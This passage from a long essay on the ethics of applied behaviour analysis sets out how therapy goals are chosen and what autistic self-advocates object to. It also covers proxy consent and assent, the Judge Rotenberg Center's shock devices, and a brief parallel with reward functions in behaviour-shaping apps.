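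Autistic adults rank the goals very differently. Mathur and colleagues describe a 2024 survey in which Chazin and colleagues asked 226 autistic adults to rate common ABA goals. The overwhelming majority said that teaching eye contact and reducing repetitive movements should never be goals, or should have very low priority. They strongly approved of teaching communication, including how to say "stop" or "no". People who can complete a survey may not speak for a child who has no language and a severe intellectual disability, and Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that some of the goals suit such children better. But a child with no speech seems to need a way to say "stop" at least as much.

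*Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* (Allen, Mellon and colleagues, 2024), a critique from inside the field, gives the example of a "no" that counts as noncompliance from an autistic client but as self-advocacy from anyone else. It makes a similar comparison between hand-flapping, which therapists may try to reduce, and foot-tapping, which other people do all day without anyone intervening.

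Insurers also influence the choice. According to Allen and colleagues, most American ABA services follow the medical model because insurance plans require it. A therapist who followed the social model of disability, which starts from the child's surroundings, might instead teach classmates to ignore harmless flapping. Winkler made a similar suggestion about Kirk's parents, but such goals don't fit easily on a form designed to record what is wrong with the child.

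### Two goals for one boy

Consider an invented six-year-old who says only a few words. He flaps his hands when he is excited, and he screams when he can't open his lunchbox. His school could ask a therapist to work on either of two goals:

1. He keeps his hands still for five minutes during story time.
2. He hands an adult a "help" card when he is stuck.

A therapist could count both behaviours, reward both with a turn on the swing, and show progress in both on a graph.

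With the first goal, the teacher gets a calmer group and the other children are less distracted. The boy might benefit too, if they stop teasing him or if flapping makes him miss the story, but the school would have to check whether either is true. He would also lose a movement that, as Bottema-Beutel and colleagues point out, many autistic people describe as an expression of joy or a way of coping. He might object by pulling his hands away, and most of the adults in the 2024 survey would probably object on his behalf.

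The second goal helps him at school, at home and with strangers, for as long as people understand the card. The teacher may even be worse off at first, because the boy will interrupt more. He could still dislike the training. If the therapist keeps jamming his lunchbox shut to create chances to practise, he has a fair complaint about the method, though probably not about the card.

A useful test is whether a goal would still be worth reaching if nobody were watching. Teaching a child to use the toilet passes, as does stopping him from hitting his own head, but keeping his hands still for appearance's sake fails. The test is only a rough guide, since not hitting other people matters because other people are there, but it identifies goals that mainly spare observers discomfort.

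The wording of the target matters too. If the boy sometimes flaps so hard that he strikes his eye, a programme to "reduce hand movements" would also reduce the harmless flapping he does out of joy. A better plan would count only the blows to his eye and leave his other flapping alone.

### Social validity

Montrose Wolf, one of the researchers who got Dicky to wear his glasses, proposed in 1978 that behaviour analysts should measure whether people value what a programme does. He called this social validity and divided it into three questions. Are the goals what society really wants? Do the participants and the people who care for them find the methods acceptable? Are they satisfied with the results, including unexpected ones? Many behaviour analysts distrusted opinions as evidence because they preferred behaviour that an observer could count. Wolf argued that the field had to collect opinions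 anyway, because counting responses cannot show whether the change was worth making.

In practice this means asking people, usually through a questionnaire or interview. A therapist might ask parents before a programme whether eye contact matters to them, and afterwards whether they would choose the treatment again. The procedure also allows the therapist to ask the child, with pictures if necessary, or to watch whether the child comes willingly to sessions.

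The weak point in Wolf's first question is the word "society". Kirk's treatment might well have passed this test in 1970, because his parents, the psychiatric manual and the law all supported the goal. Rekers's defence is close to a social validity assessment that left out the boy. The answers depend on whom the researcher asks, and a parent exhausted by a child's screaming may sincerely approve of something the child would refuse.

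Researchers seldom asked people for their views. James Carr and colleagues (1999) reviewed the first 31 years of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* and found measures of social validity in fewer than 13% of its articles. Practice may have improved since then, but in 2026, nearly half a century after Wolf's article, Mathur and colleagues still wrote that behaviour analysts "have begun" to study the question from autistic people's point of view.

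### What counts as a problem?

Even when researchers don't ask anyone, they can at least explain why they want a behaviour to stop. In a 2025 review (abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Research Review*), Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues checked how often researchers did so in 102 studies of non-drug treatments for autistic children up to age eight. Every study compared groups of children and measured at least one "problem behaviour", which the reviewers defined as a behaviour that the researchers wanted to reduce or eliminate.

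In 62% of the studies, which involved young children, reducing behaviour was a stated purpose of the study or the treatment. Only 33% gave a reason for targeting the behaviour, about 28% gave any explanation of how the researchers understood it, and 8% offered a conceptual definition.

The measures were a problem too. The researchers most often used standard questionnaires that parents fill in. Only two of the ten most common had passed checks on six kinds of validity with autistic people. All but one of the scales either covered unusual but harmless behaviour or mixed it with harmful behaviour, such as self-injury.

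A scale that combines harmless and harmful behaviours can make a treatment look more useful than it is. If a parent rates their son's hand-flapping and head-hitting at 8 each, the total is 16. If after six months the flapping is down to 2 and the head-hitting is still at 8, the total is 10. The researchers could report a large drop in problem behaviour even though the boy hurts himself as often as before.

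These figures cover several kinds of treatment, not only ABA, and the review left out studies that follow one child at a time, a design behaviour analysts have used for much of their research. A missing explanation also doesn't prove that a goal was bad, since researchers studying self-injury may have thought the reason for reducing it too obvious to state. But the reviewers found that most of the common measures included harmless behaviour, and the reason for changing that is not obvious.

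### Choosing a target for a machine

The developer of a behaviour-shaping AI system also chooses its target when writing the reward function. The target was steps in HeartSteps, pills taken in REINFORCE and mood ratings in StayWell, but the same kind of algorithm would work the same way with any other number as its target.

The person who writes the formula may not decide what it rewards. An employer might buy a wellness app and ask for fewer sick days. An insurer might prefer fewer claims, and a company that sells advertising might want people to open the app more often. The user may have a different goal, such as climbing the stairs without getting out of breath.

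Take an office worker who wants to walk more. He sets the goal himself, and the app's developer scores each message by the extra steps he takes that day, with one point per 100 steps. The company also earns money when he opens the app, so a manager asks for a second term:

reward = (extra steps ÷ 100) + *w* × (1 if he opens the app tomorrow, 0 if not)

The company chooses the weight *w*. Suppose the app can send either of two messages. "Leave your phone at your desk and take a walk" brings 300 extra steps on average, and he opens the app the next day 40% of the time. "Check in tomorrow to keep your streak" brings 100 extra steps, but he opens the app 90% of the time. The average rewards are then:

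| Weight on opening the app (*w*) | "Take a walk" | "Keep your streak" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

With a weight of 0, the app learns to send him for a walk. With a weight above 4, it learns to protect his streak, and he walks less than he could have. He didn't choose the weight, but it is all that differs between the two cases. The algorithm and the messages are the same, and he still sees his own goal of walking more on the screen.

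A goal the user sets is safer because he can drop it when it stops suiting him, but it can still be a bad one. Someone with an eating disorder may ask an app to help her eat less. Many users will also accept the first number the app suggests, and for them the developer has largely chosen the target. Even a sincere goal has to be replaced by something a phone can measure. Rekers and Lovaas justified Kirk's treatment on the grounds that he would otherwise be miserable as an adult, but they measured which toys he picked up. An app makes a milder version of the same substitution when it counts steps for a man who wants to climb stairs more easily.

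A company's goal is not always bad for the user. The REINFORCE researchers chose pill-taking as the target, and most of their patients would probably have chosen the same. Asking who benefits and who would object, as with the boy's goals, is therefore more useful than asking only who entered the target.

Developers have one advantage over the researchers in the 2025 review, because a reward function has to be exact before a computer can use it. Even with Meta's chatbot, somebody decided to count hearts and chose how much weight to give them. A company could publish that decision with its reasons and ask users for their opinion, which would put Wolf's first question to the people whose behaviour the system changes. The office worker might accept a small weight on opening the app if it keeps the app free, but he has to know about a weight of 10 before he can object to it.

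## What do autistic self-advocates object to, and how do behaviour analysts reply?

Many of ABA's harshest critics are autistic. Self-advocates, disabled people who speak about policy and services on their own behalf, have objected to it for more than twenty years. Some had the therapy as children, while others never had it but object to what its supporters say about autistic people.

The dispute has roughly three sides. Abolitionists think nobody should use ABA. Reformers, many of them behaviour analysts, want to keep its methods but change its goals and the way therapists treat refusal. Defenders think the field has already given up its worst practices and that most of the remaining criticisms are wrong. Autistic people don't all take the same side. Leaf and colleagues, for example, defend the field, and some of them are autistic.

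### The goal of looking non-autistic

Michelle Dawson, an autistic Canadian researcher, made an early version of the case in *The Misbehaviour of Behaviourists* (2004). She accepts that ABA is powerful and that autistic children can learn skills from it, but she objects to using it to remove rocking and hand-flapping, or to impose pointing and eye contact. She argues that researchers don't know what the underlying difference in autism is, so they can't know which behaviours help an autistic person cope with it.

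Dawson describes a blind boy who makes no eye contact, doesn't point, has rigid rituals for placing objects and reacts badly to small changes. She mentions his blindness only after listing these behaviours, which make him sound like a candidate for ABA. The example shows how much a judgement about behaviour depends on knowing the reason for it. It doesn't show that every autistic behaviour has a good reason. A movement nobody can explain may have no purpose, but that possibility is a poor reason to spend months getting rid of it.

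Ari Ne'eman, who co-founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), points out in *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote "Passing"* (2021) that critics have had to show that a trait does not need suppressing. Ne'eman would instead require those who want to suppress a trait to show that it does, because masking (hiding autistic traits to pass as non-autistic) is tiring and goes along with poor mental health. Under Ne'eman's rule, therapists should suppress a trait only if doing so prevents harm and is the least burdensome way of preventing it.

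Stopping self-injury passes this test, but teaching eye contact usually doesn't. An autistic child may well have trouble communicating, but there are other ways to signal attention, and the effort of making eye contact can distract the child from what the other person is saying. A parent's wish for the child to look normal is never enough on its own to pass the test.

Leaf and colleagues doubt that the most successful children in Lovaas's programme were masking, because researchers assessed them with standardised measures such as IQ tests. They have a point about IQ, since a child can't solve test problems by pretending. But the researchers also looked at classroom placement and whether a child still met the criteria for autism. Those criteria largely describe what an observer can see, so a child who hides his discomfort all day could do well on both of these measures.

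Another defence is that teaching someone a new behaviour doesn't mean refusing to accept them. A behaviour analyst writing in *Neurodiversity* (2025) finds it perplexing that some activists think it always does. This is a fair answer to people who object to all teaching, but Ne'eman and ASAN don't. ASAN's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021), a guide to the ethics of autism services, accepts toilet training and reading lessons, as long as the reason for them isn't just that other children of the same age can do these things.

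Reformers have largely conceded this objection. *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention* (2021), which defends play-based behavioural teaching, reports that even autistic people who had good experiences of therapy say it can focus too much on making children appear normal.

### Learning not to refuse

The second objection concerns what a child learns from being rewarded for doing as she is told. Autism Society (2023) quotes an autistic person who says that learning to suppress "your own feelings of safety for someone else's approval" is very dangerous for autistic people, who are already at higher risk of sexual assault.

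ABA's own principles suggest how this might happen. Suppose a therapist teaches a girl to touch her nose, then clap, then stack blocks, rewarding her each time she follows the instruction. The actions vary over thousands of trials, but in every trial an adult gives an instruction and she obeys. Behaviour analysts want skills to carry over to new people and places, and obedience may carry over too. If she protests and the therapist continues, the protests go unrewarded and may fade, a process behaviour analysts call extinction.

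ASAN therefore condemns pestering someone until they say yes, and programmes that treat simply saying no as "non-compliance". It doesn't claim that a child's refusal always decides the matter, since a frightened child may still need a vaccination. In an example from the plain-language edition, a boy called Marco keeps running into the road and doesn't want to learn to cross it safely. His teacher explains why he has to, practises with him at the crossing, and stops whenever he needs a break.

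Travers and Tincani (2025), in *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice*, call the charge of coercion unfounded and maintain that more than fifty years of evidence shows that ABA supports autonomy. They are right that a child gains some control over her life when she learns to ask for a drink or a break. But a programme could teach her to ask for things while weakening her ability to refuse them.

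Some families still see refusal as a symptom. In *Parent perspectives on services available to autistic children in Canada* (2026), the "negative" behaviours that parents wanted ABA to reduce included refusing tasks, self-injury and running away. "Refusing tasks" could mean refusing to do a worksheet or refusing to wear a seat belt, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

The link to sexual assault is plausible, but the comment the Autism Society quotes is a warning, not evidence that ABA raises the risk. To test the link, researchers would have to compare how readily treated and untreated autistic people refuse an unwelcome request. Even without that research, a therapist can teach a child to say "stop", stop when he says it, and record how often adults overrule him. Allen and colleagues make choice and assent, the child's own agreement, central to their proposals for reform.

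### Selling back what a child loves

A reward works best when the child can't get it any other way. Suppose a five-year-old spends his afternoons lining up toy trains. His therapist correctly sees that trains are the best reward, puts them on a high shelf, and lets him have one for a minute after every five right answers. His scores improve, but he now has to earn time with the trains he used to play with freely.

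ASAN says therapists should never use food, drink, toys, favourite objects, breaks, attention or special interests (the subjects an autistic person loves intensely) as rewards. Giving up punishment doesn't answer the objection, because a child may still experience a withheld reward as a punishment.

Leaf and colleagues reply to complaints about harshness that Lovaas's programme for young children aimed for at least 100 rewards to every punishment. Even if therapists kept to that ratio, it wouldn't help the boy with the trains, because each train handed back to him counts as a reward. Depriving him more severely can therefore make the ratio look better.

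A better defence is that ordinary parents do the same thing when they allow television only after homework. ASAN suggests asking whether people would accept a practice if someone did it to a non-autistic child. Television after homework passes that test, but making a thirsty child work for water fails it, and keeping a boy's trains on a shelf for twenty hours a week probably does too.

By that standard, ASAN's list is too broad. In the play lesson on colours described earlier, a boy who asks for a toy car gets it once he has said "the red car". Read literally, ASAN's rule against using toys as rewards would forbid this, although adults ask all children "which one?" How much the adult has taken away to make the lesson work matters more, as does whether the boy can have the car later without earning it.

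The same distinction applies to software. A walking app that gives out points takes nothing away from its user. If it locked his favourite music until he had walked 5,000 steps, it would be treating him much as the therapist treated the boy with the trains.

### Behaviour and the reasons for it

Self-advocates also object that ABA changes what people do without regard for what they feel. The autistic writer Max Sparrow argued that children trained not to react to painful noise or light may look calmer while being in as much pain as before. ASAN gives the example of Joshua, who curls up and cries when he gets bad headaches. His therapist sends him to a doctor, who gives him medicine, rather than trying to stop the crying.

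The charge is partly wrong as a description of good practice. Behaviour analysts are supposed to do a functional assessment first, and Leaf and colleagues want therapists to check a child's mood and happiness when they decide how many hours to provide. But the categories in a functional assessment are crude. If a girl keeps running out of the school canteen, her therapist will probably record the reason as "escape", whether the canteen is boring or the noise hurts her ears. The therapist could then reward her for staying a minute longer each day, and the chart would look equally good in both cases. ASAN would want the school to deal with the noise first.

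Ne'eman found the same problem in clinical trials. Researchers adapted a scale for obsessive-compulsive disorder for use in autism, and made it a main measure of success. The adapted scale covers hand-flapping, lining up objects and watching the same film repeatedly. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually find their rituals distressing, whereas autistic people mostly repeat things for pleasure or to calm themselves. A lower score in an autistic person could therefore mean less enjoyment rather than less distress.

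Asking or watching the child helps, but even a smile is weak evidence if a therapist has been rewarding smiles. A phone provides less evidence than a therapist can get in person. HeartSteps can count the steps a user takes after a message, but the count is the same whether he enjoyed the walk or went because the app made him feel guilty.

### Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's argument

The most systematic case against ABA is *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"* (2020), by the philosophers Wilkenfeld and McCarthy. They grant ABA's supporters, for the sake of argument, that autism is a disability and that ABA changes behaviour, but still conclude that it usually wrongs the child. Their main target is intensive programmes of 25 to 40 hours a week, though they think the problem extends to anything based on behaviourist principles.

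Their example is Patient X, a boy who struggles with language, is obsessed with professional wrestling, shakes his arms, and has stopped going to school because the noise overwhelms him. The central argument runs as follows:

1. Even a young child has an interest in acting on his own preferences and in developing them into lasting passions.
2. If ABA changes a child's behaviour, it either changes the desires behind it or leaves them as they were.
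3. If it changes the desires, it forcibly closes off some of the people he might have become.
4. If it leaves them alone, it trains him to act against what he wants.
5. ABA therefore interferes with his autonomy either way, and only a strong enough benefit could justify that.

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy separate the authority to make a decision from the interests the decision-maker has to consider, so the first premise doesn't require letting a four-year-old choose his own medical treatment. Parents can have the authority and still give too little weight to what the child cares about. Kirk Murphy's case shows why the distinction is needed, because his parents agreed to his treatment.

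They support the third and fourth premises by comparing ABA to gay conversion therapy. They think it would be wrong to give a gay teenager a pill that made him heterosexual, even if it had no side effects, because it would replace desires that shape how he sees the world. They consider a therapy that left him gay but trained him to marry a woman worse, and also closer to what ABA does, because studies of ABA mostly measure skills and behaviour and autistic adults often say they learned to put on an act.

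To show that ABA is wrong overall, and not just that it interferes with autonomy, Wilkenfeld and McCarthy also argue that its benefits are uncertain, its hours leave less time for play, some people report lasting distress, and it puts the whole burden of fitting in on the autistic child. They make an exception for immediate danger. A child with pica, who persistently eats things that aren't food, could poison herself, and no change in society would make that safe. Even then, they say, therapists should use ABA only if nothing less disruptive works, and only on the dangerous behaviour.

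This is a strong argument against training Patient X to keep his arms still or stop talking about wrestling. It also weakens the most common defence of ABA, which is that it works, because a boy is worse off if therapy succeeds in teaching him to hide what he loves than if it fails.

The argument is much weaker against teaching him to communicate. The fourth premise leaves out the possibility that his desires stay the same and he gets better at acting on them. If he is thirsty and learns to ask for water, he isn't pretending and hasn't become someone else. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy see part of this problem. They agree that language and school are reasonable goals, but object to pursuing them with rewards while paying too little attention to what the child thinks and feels. That may be a good objection to a particular programme, but the comparison with conversion therapy does little to support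 it.

They also reply that toilet training or speech training may hide whatever was holding the child back, and could do unforeseen damage later. They offer little evidence for this, and the same objection would apply to much ordinary teaching. They suggest that children without speech often communicate perfectly well with people who pay attention, but a paramedic who has never met a boy may not understand the gestures his sister does.

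Graber and Graber (2023), in *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Abolitionist Neurodiversity Critique*, reply that such objections justify changing ABA but not abolishing it. That conclusion is convincing for a programme that teaches a child to ask for water or to say that something hurts. But it doesn't justify programmes that train away hand-flapping, and Wilkenfeld and McCarthy still have the stronger argument about those.

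They exclude consenting adults from their argument, so they wouldn't necessarily object to a walking app. The planned version of HeartSteps is meant to change how people feel about exercise, which is a change in desires, but its users could choose it for that reason, while a three-year-old in therapy has no such choice.

### Has ABA changed enough?

Defenders often reply that critics are describing the ABA of the past. Leaf and colleagues stress that therapists rarely use shock now and should set each child's hours individually. They also say that no data link any number of hours to harm, and that a school week is 30 to 35 hours. The comparison with school is a bit misleading, because school includes breaks and long stretches when nobody is watching a particular child, while intensive ABA is mostly one-to-one, and some children have it on top of school. The lack of data is also weak evidence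 that long hours are safe if researchers seldom looked for harm.

ASAN says "new ABA" uses gentler methods for the same goal, making children less autistic. This criticism is fair if a therapist has replaced a stern "No" with a sticker but is still working on eye contact, and less fair if the therapist now spends the session teaching the child to use a speech device, because then the goal has changed too.

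Dawson raises a harder problem for those who say the harsh methods are in the past. Lovaas's 1987 study, which made ABA famous, included a smaller test in which children improved suddenly and steadily only after therapists added aversives. Either the aversives were essential, and the study's results aren't evidence for today's gentler programmes, or they weren't, and the researchers hit children needlessly. Defenders can avoid this problem by relying on newer trials without aversives, but then they can't cite the field's most impressive results.

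Some people who have delivered ABA have come to agree with the critics. *I am a disillusioned BCBA* (NeuroClastic, 2020), written by a board-certified behaviour analyst, complains that the field works in isolation and that the person who spends the day with the child has usually had only a crash course. Leaf and colleagues admit that practitioners vary in skill, as licensed drivers do. But a three-year-old with few words can't easily complain about a bad practitioner, as most passengers could about a bad driver, and depends on somebody else noticing.

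Parents may not hear these objections until their child is older. *Why No Autistic Child Should Be in ABA* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2020) is by a mother who came across the case against ABA only when her son was a teenager. She blames the autism organisations that recommend the therapy to families of newly diagnosed children.

### Abolition, reform or defence

Part of the disagreement is about what "ABA" means, so the two sides could classify the same good therapy differently. Leaf and colleagues apply the term to any use of behavioural principles to improve socially important behaviour, which could include teaching a child to use a speech device. ASAN says in its plain-language edition that nobody should ever use ABA. It also says that some good services call themselves ABA because insurers won't pay for them otherwise, and that these aren't really ABA.

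ASAN considers applied behaviour analysis as a whole discredited by its history of aversives and conversion therapy and by its aim of making children seem less autistic. Travers and Tincani regard such criticisms as myths and worry that behaviour analysts have started repeating them.

Reformers think responding to autistic people is part of the job. In *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, Mathur, Renz and Tarbox (2024) write that autistic people know their own lives better than anyone else does, and warn colleagues against dismissing a complaint because the person making it is autistic or has no professional credentials. In *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, McComas, Wilczynski and colleagues (2025) go further and offer practitioners a beginner's guide to finding and removing prejudice against disabled people in their own work. Autistic and non-autistic authors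 have written some of the reform proposals together.

Abolishing ABA would be simpler if families had other services. Where insurance pays only for ABA, ending it tomorrow could leave a child who hits his own head with no help. The risk with reform is that clinics adopt the new vocabulary and carry on as before. A parent could check whether a clinic has changed by asking what the targets are and what happens when the child says no.

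In 2023 the dispute reached the American Medical Association, whose policy supporting insurance coverage of autism treatment named ABA as an example. Medical students proposed removing the name, and the association adopted wording that supports evidence-based services without mentioning ABA. This was a smaller change than the withdrawal of support that critics welcomed, since the association didn't oppose ABA and insurers could go on paying for it.

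In 2025 and 2026, two behaviour analysts talked with two scholars from critical autism studies, a field that questions the idea of autism as a defect. The scholars put questions to the analysts, who answered and asked their own, and the four published the exchange as two articles, one for each field. In the article for behaviour analysts, Mathur and colleagues write that analysts can either defend themselves against criticism or listen and respond to it. The scholars still maintained that no therapy meant to make autistic people seem normal can respect neurodiversity. But they were willing to discuss whether ABA could give up that aim, which an outright abolitionist might regard as a waste of time.

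### Who speaks for people with little or no speech?

Defenders often point out that the best-known autistic critics write essays and argue policy, while many children in ABA can't speak. Michelle Hughes and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2023 that 26.7% of autistic eight-year-olds have profound autism, which they defined as having little or no speech or an IQ below 50. Either criterion is enough, so the group includes some children who can't speak but understand a good deal.

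The historian Amy Lutz argues that self-advocates misjudge profoundly autistic people. In *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2025), she says that recent attacks on ABA rest on an "intact mind" assumption, the belief that even profoundly autistic people have typical intelligence hidden behind their disability. She traces this belief largely to psychoanalytic ideas of the mid-twentieth century. If it is false, a critic who tries to imagine how a profoundly autistic boy experiences his therapy may be imagining their own reaction instead.

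This is a good criticism of the claim that children without speech generally communicate perfectly well, but it applies less well to ASAN's guide. ASAN tells therapists to presume that a person can learn with the right support, but it says that someone who can't speak may or may not have trouble understanding language. It also says that autistic people with intellectual disabilities and those without speech have the worst services, are too often offered only ABA, and should come first in research.

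Most of the objections also apply to autistic people with severe intellectual disabilities. Ne'eman's test is whether a behaviour does harm, and hand-flapping is no more harmful in a boy with an IQ of 40. He may have less to gain from looking typical, since people will notice his disability anyway. Severe disability strengthens the case for some goals, however. If a child runs into traffic and can't understand a warning, adults have more reason to train him to stop at the kerb, even if he dislikes the training.

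Parents know things that a self-advocate who has never met their child can't, such as whether he sleeps, what sets off his screaming and how often he runs away. But parents also have their own interests. WHYY's *How a therapy once seen as a victory for autistic kids* recalls that ABA promised some parents a normal child and others a more manageable family life. A manageable home can be good for the child too, but it isn't the same as what he wants. Parents also disagree with each other. In the Canadian survey, some valued ABA for teaching children to use the toilet or put on their shoes, while others objected to goals that made a child appear normal.

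For a long time, the people making decisions about ABA consulted hardly any autistic people. Dawson describes a Canadian court case over public funding for ABA in which none of the witnesses were autistic. When she asked one of the expert witnesses about involving autistic people in decisions on research and treatment, he called the idea absurd. Autistic adults might not have resembled every child in the case, but some could have told the court from experience what it was like to be an autistic child.

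Adults who went through ABA can say what it felt like, and parents can say what happens at home when nobody intervenes. Neither can report what a particular boy who doesn't speak thinks of his own therapy, but he can show some of it by going to the table willingly or by crying when the therapist's car arrives.

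## Can someone else consent to having a person's behaviour shaped?

A boy who cries when his therapist's car arrives can't cancel the session, because his parents made the agreement with the clinic. Proxy consent is permission from a parent, guardian or court for someone who can't legally consent. Nearly all ABA with young children depends on it, and so does most of their medical care. But Kirk Murphy's parents gave proxy consent too, so a parent's consent alone can't make a treatment right. It also matters how the parents decided, and whether anything the child did could have changed their decision.

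### Three ways of deciding

Under the best-interests standard, a parent or guardian weighs the likely benefits and harms and picks whatever would leave the person best off. Substituted judgment means choosing what the person would choose if he were able to decide. In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision himself, with people he trusts explaining the options in a way he can follow.

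Suppose a 19-year-old named Daniel speaks only a few words and bites his hand so hard that he has infected sores. A clinic offers 20 hours of ABA a week. It plans to use music videos as the reward, so he could no longer watch them whenever he likes. His mother is his legal guardian.

If Daniel's mother goes by his best interests, she will weigh the infections against what he would lose to the treatment, including most of his free afternoons and his videos. She might accept work on the biting but refuse to let the clinic ration his music. This standard can be applied to anyone, even a baby who has never expressed a view. Its weakness is that it depends on the mother's idea of a good life. If she thought looking normal was a large part of happiness, she could conclude in good faith that the treatment should also stop his harmless hand-flapping.

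To use substituted judgment, Daniel's mother needs evidence of what he would choose. He walks out when visitors stay longer than an hour, and he once put up with a dental filling because he had his headphones on. She might conclude that he would agree to short sessions with music playing but refuse the 20 hours. But the standard suits people who used to make their own decisions, such as a woman with dementia who always refused sleeping pills. Daniel never has, so his mother must imagine him without his disability, and she may mostly give that imagined man her own opinions.

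Judges have the same difficulty. In a case that went to the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2023), a judge had concluded that a woman known as C.A. would consent to antipsychotic drugs if she were not incapacitated. C.A. appealed, arguing that there was too little evidence that she was incapacitated or that she would consent. A court can therefore attribute a choice to someone who is disputing it.

With supported decision-making, Daniel's mother might show him photographs, let him try one session at the clinic and a week with a bracelet he can chew, and see which he goes back to. If he picks the bracelet and the sores get worse, she would show him the sores and ask again. This approach gives the most weight to his own wishes, but a supporter can steer him by the way she presents the photographs, and he may not grasp that he could lose a finger to an infection. If he can't decide even with help,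 someone else has to decide for him. The parents of a four-year-old have the legal authority to decide in any case, though they can use the same methods to find out what she wants.

### How a child says no

Assent, the child's own agreement, doesn't have to be spoken. A child can give it by walking to the table or reaching for the materials. He can withdraw it by turning away, pushing the materials onto the floor, leaving, crying, or handing over a "stop" card if somebody has taught him to use one.

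These signs are ambiguous. If he pushes a cup away, he may be bored with cups or want the therapist to go home. Some frightened children go still and quiet, so a lack of protest isn't assent either. A sensible therapist would ask the parents beforehand how this child shows that he has had enough, and agree with them on how to respond. For example, turning away might earn him a break, and leaving the table might end the session.

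According to Allen and colleagues, the ethics code for behaviour analysts in force until January 2022 mentioned dignity and respect only in connection with research. It gave clients a right to effective treatment but did not specify who judges whether a treatment is effective. The current code makes dignity a core principle and adds language on clients' self-determination. It also requires behaviour analysts to obtain a client's assent "when applicable", which leaves them to decide when assent is applicable.

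Allen and colleagues aren't sure the changes go far enough. They also point out that a client's rights are hard to protect when it isn't clear who the client is. If a mother signs the contract, an insurer pays and a child receives the therapy, the therapist could do exactly what the mother wants and believe that this respects the client.

Published research can also leave out a child's refusals. If a paper reports only the number of correct answers, readers can't tell how many sessions the child tried to leave. Researchers could report refusals too, since they already record what the child does on every trial.

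### Can therapy train a child to look willing?

Parents and therapists often answer criticism of ABA by saying that the child loves it and asks to go. Real Social Skills' *Appearing to enjoy behavior modificiation is not meaningful*, a self-advocate's blog post, gives the most serious objection to relying on assent. Smiling, praising the therapist and asking for a session are all behaviours, and rewards work on them as on any others. Even if smiling isn't in the treatment plan, a child will probably look happy more often if the therapist is a little warmer with him when he does. His smile is then partly a product of the therapy, so it is poor evidence that the therapy is good for him.

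The blogger also describes a two-year-old who loves books and can have them only in therapy sessions, so he asks for sessions. The adult stops reading whenever he rocks, looks at his hand or moves out of position. Other children learn to hide what they love because adults take it away and give it back only as a reward. For a disabled person who has been through this, the blogger writes, "what do you like?" can be a deeply personal question.

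This argument shows convincingly that children's apparent enjoyment of ABA proves little, but it doesn't show that they are unhappy. Crying is stronger evidence of how a child feels, because a programme that rewards cheerfulness and ignores distress pushes him towards smiling. If he still cries when the car arrives, after months in which crying has never got him anything, he is doing so in spite of his training.

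Behaviour analysts can reply that their own methods offer a better test than smiles. Suppose a boy comes to the table on nine afternoons out of ten, and the table is the only place he can play with his toy trains. His therapist could put the same trains in the next room, with an equally friendly adult and no tasks. If he still comes to the table on seven afternoons out of ten, he probably likes something about the lessons. If he comes only once, he was coming for the trains, and his parents could no longer say that he loves the lessons. That wouldn't prove that the teaching is wrong, because most children would choose trains over any lesson.

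Another answer, from Allen and colleagues, is to ask people who have left therapy. They cite two behaviour analysts, Veneziano and Shea, who think it would be a mistake not to seek feedback from former clients. An adult who no longer depends on a therapist for his favourite things has less reason to please the therapist. This approach helps least with people who never learned to speak, and their feedback comes too late for a child in therapy now.

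Neither answer would satisfy the blogger, who considers ABA irredeemable because it uses rewards to make people do things they don't want to do. The blogger writes, "People who can't say no, can't say yes meaningfully." A therapist can partly answer this objection by teaching the child to refuse and then honouring the refusals. If "stop" has ended the last twenty sessions in which he said it, his decision to stay in the next one is some evidence of consent.

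### The Judge Rotenberg Center

Parents and courts have consented to painful electric shocks for residents of the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts. The centre, formerly the Behavior Research Institute, dates from 1971 and takes people with conditions ranging from autism to psychosis. According to The New York Times' *Court Overturns F.D.A. Ban on School’s Electric Shock Devices* (2021), the resident wears a pack with wires running to an arm or a leg, and a member of staff sets off the shock by remote control. The shocks are 60 volts and 15 milliamps, in two-second bursts, according to Boston Magazine's *The Shocking Truth*. The centre makes the device itself and calls it a graduated electronic decelerator.

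An earlier device, the Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System, detected a blow to the head and delivered a shock without anyone pressing a button. This automation keeps the target narrow, because a sensor for head-banging won't respond to swearing, but it also means nobody has to look at the person before the shock comes.

The case for the centre's device rests on very severe injuries. Judge Sentelle (2021), in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, writes that the centre admits patients other facilities couldn't treat, and that some have injured themselves so badly that they had brain injuries, protruding broken bones or blindness. PureSource News (2026) quotes the centre's director, Glenda Crookes, on a resident who spent seven years under constant restraint before his mother asked to try the device. Within 30 days, Crookes says, he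 was off medication and out of restraints, and he went to his sister's bat mitzvah. This is the director's account, but a mother who had seen such a change would have a strong reason to consent.

Massachusetts requires more than parental consent. Clinicians must certify that other treatments haven't worked, a peer-review committee and a human-rights committee must approve the plan, and a state court must find the treatment appropriate for that person. Much of this system dates from a 1987 consent decree, a court-approved settlement between the centre and the state.

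The courts have used substituted judgment there. In 1987 a judge issued an order on that basis for David, according to a ruling available from the Center for Public Representation (2019). In 1989 the judge ordered the state to pay for his care at the institute unless it could propose an alternative that satisfied the court. The difficulty Daniel's mother faced is even greater here. To decide whether someone disabled from birth would choose painful treatment, a judge has to imagine a person with the same injuries but without the disability, who has never existed.

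These approvals involve far more scrutiny than ordinary ABA gets, yet staff have shocked people for behaviour much less serious than the injuries that justify the device. Mother Jones' *The School of Shock* reports that Rob's parents sent him to the centre in 1999, when he was 13. In Arthur's *School of Shock* (2007), a reprint of the same article, Rob says staff shocked him for aggression but also for yelling or cursing. Several times they tied him face down to a board and shocked him repeatedly. He became less aggressive, but he also thought about killing himself.

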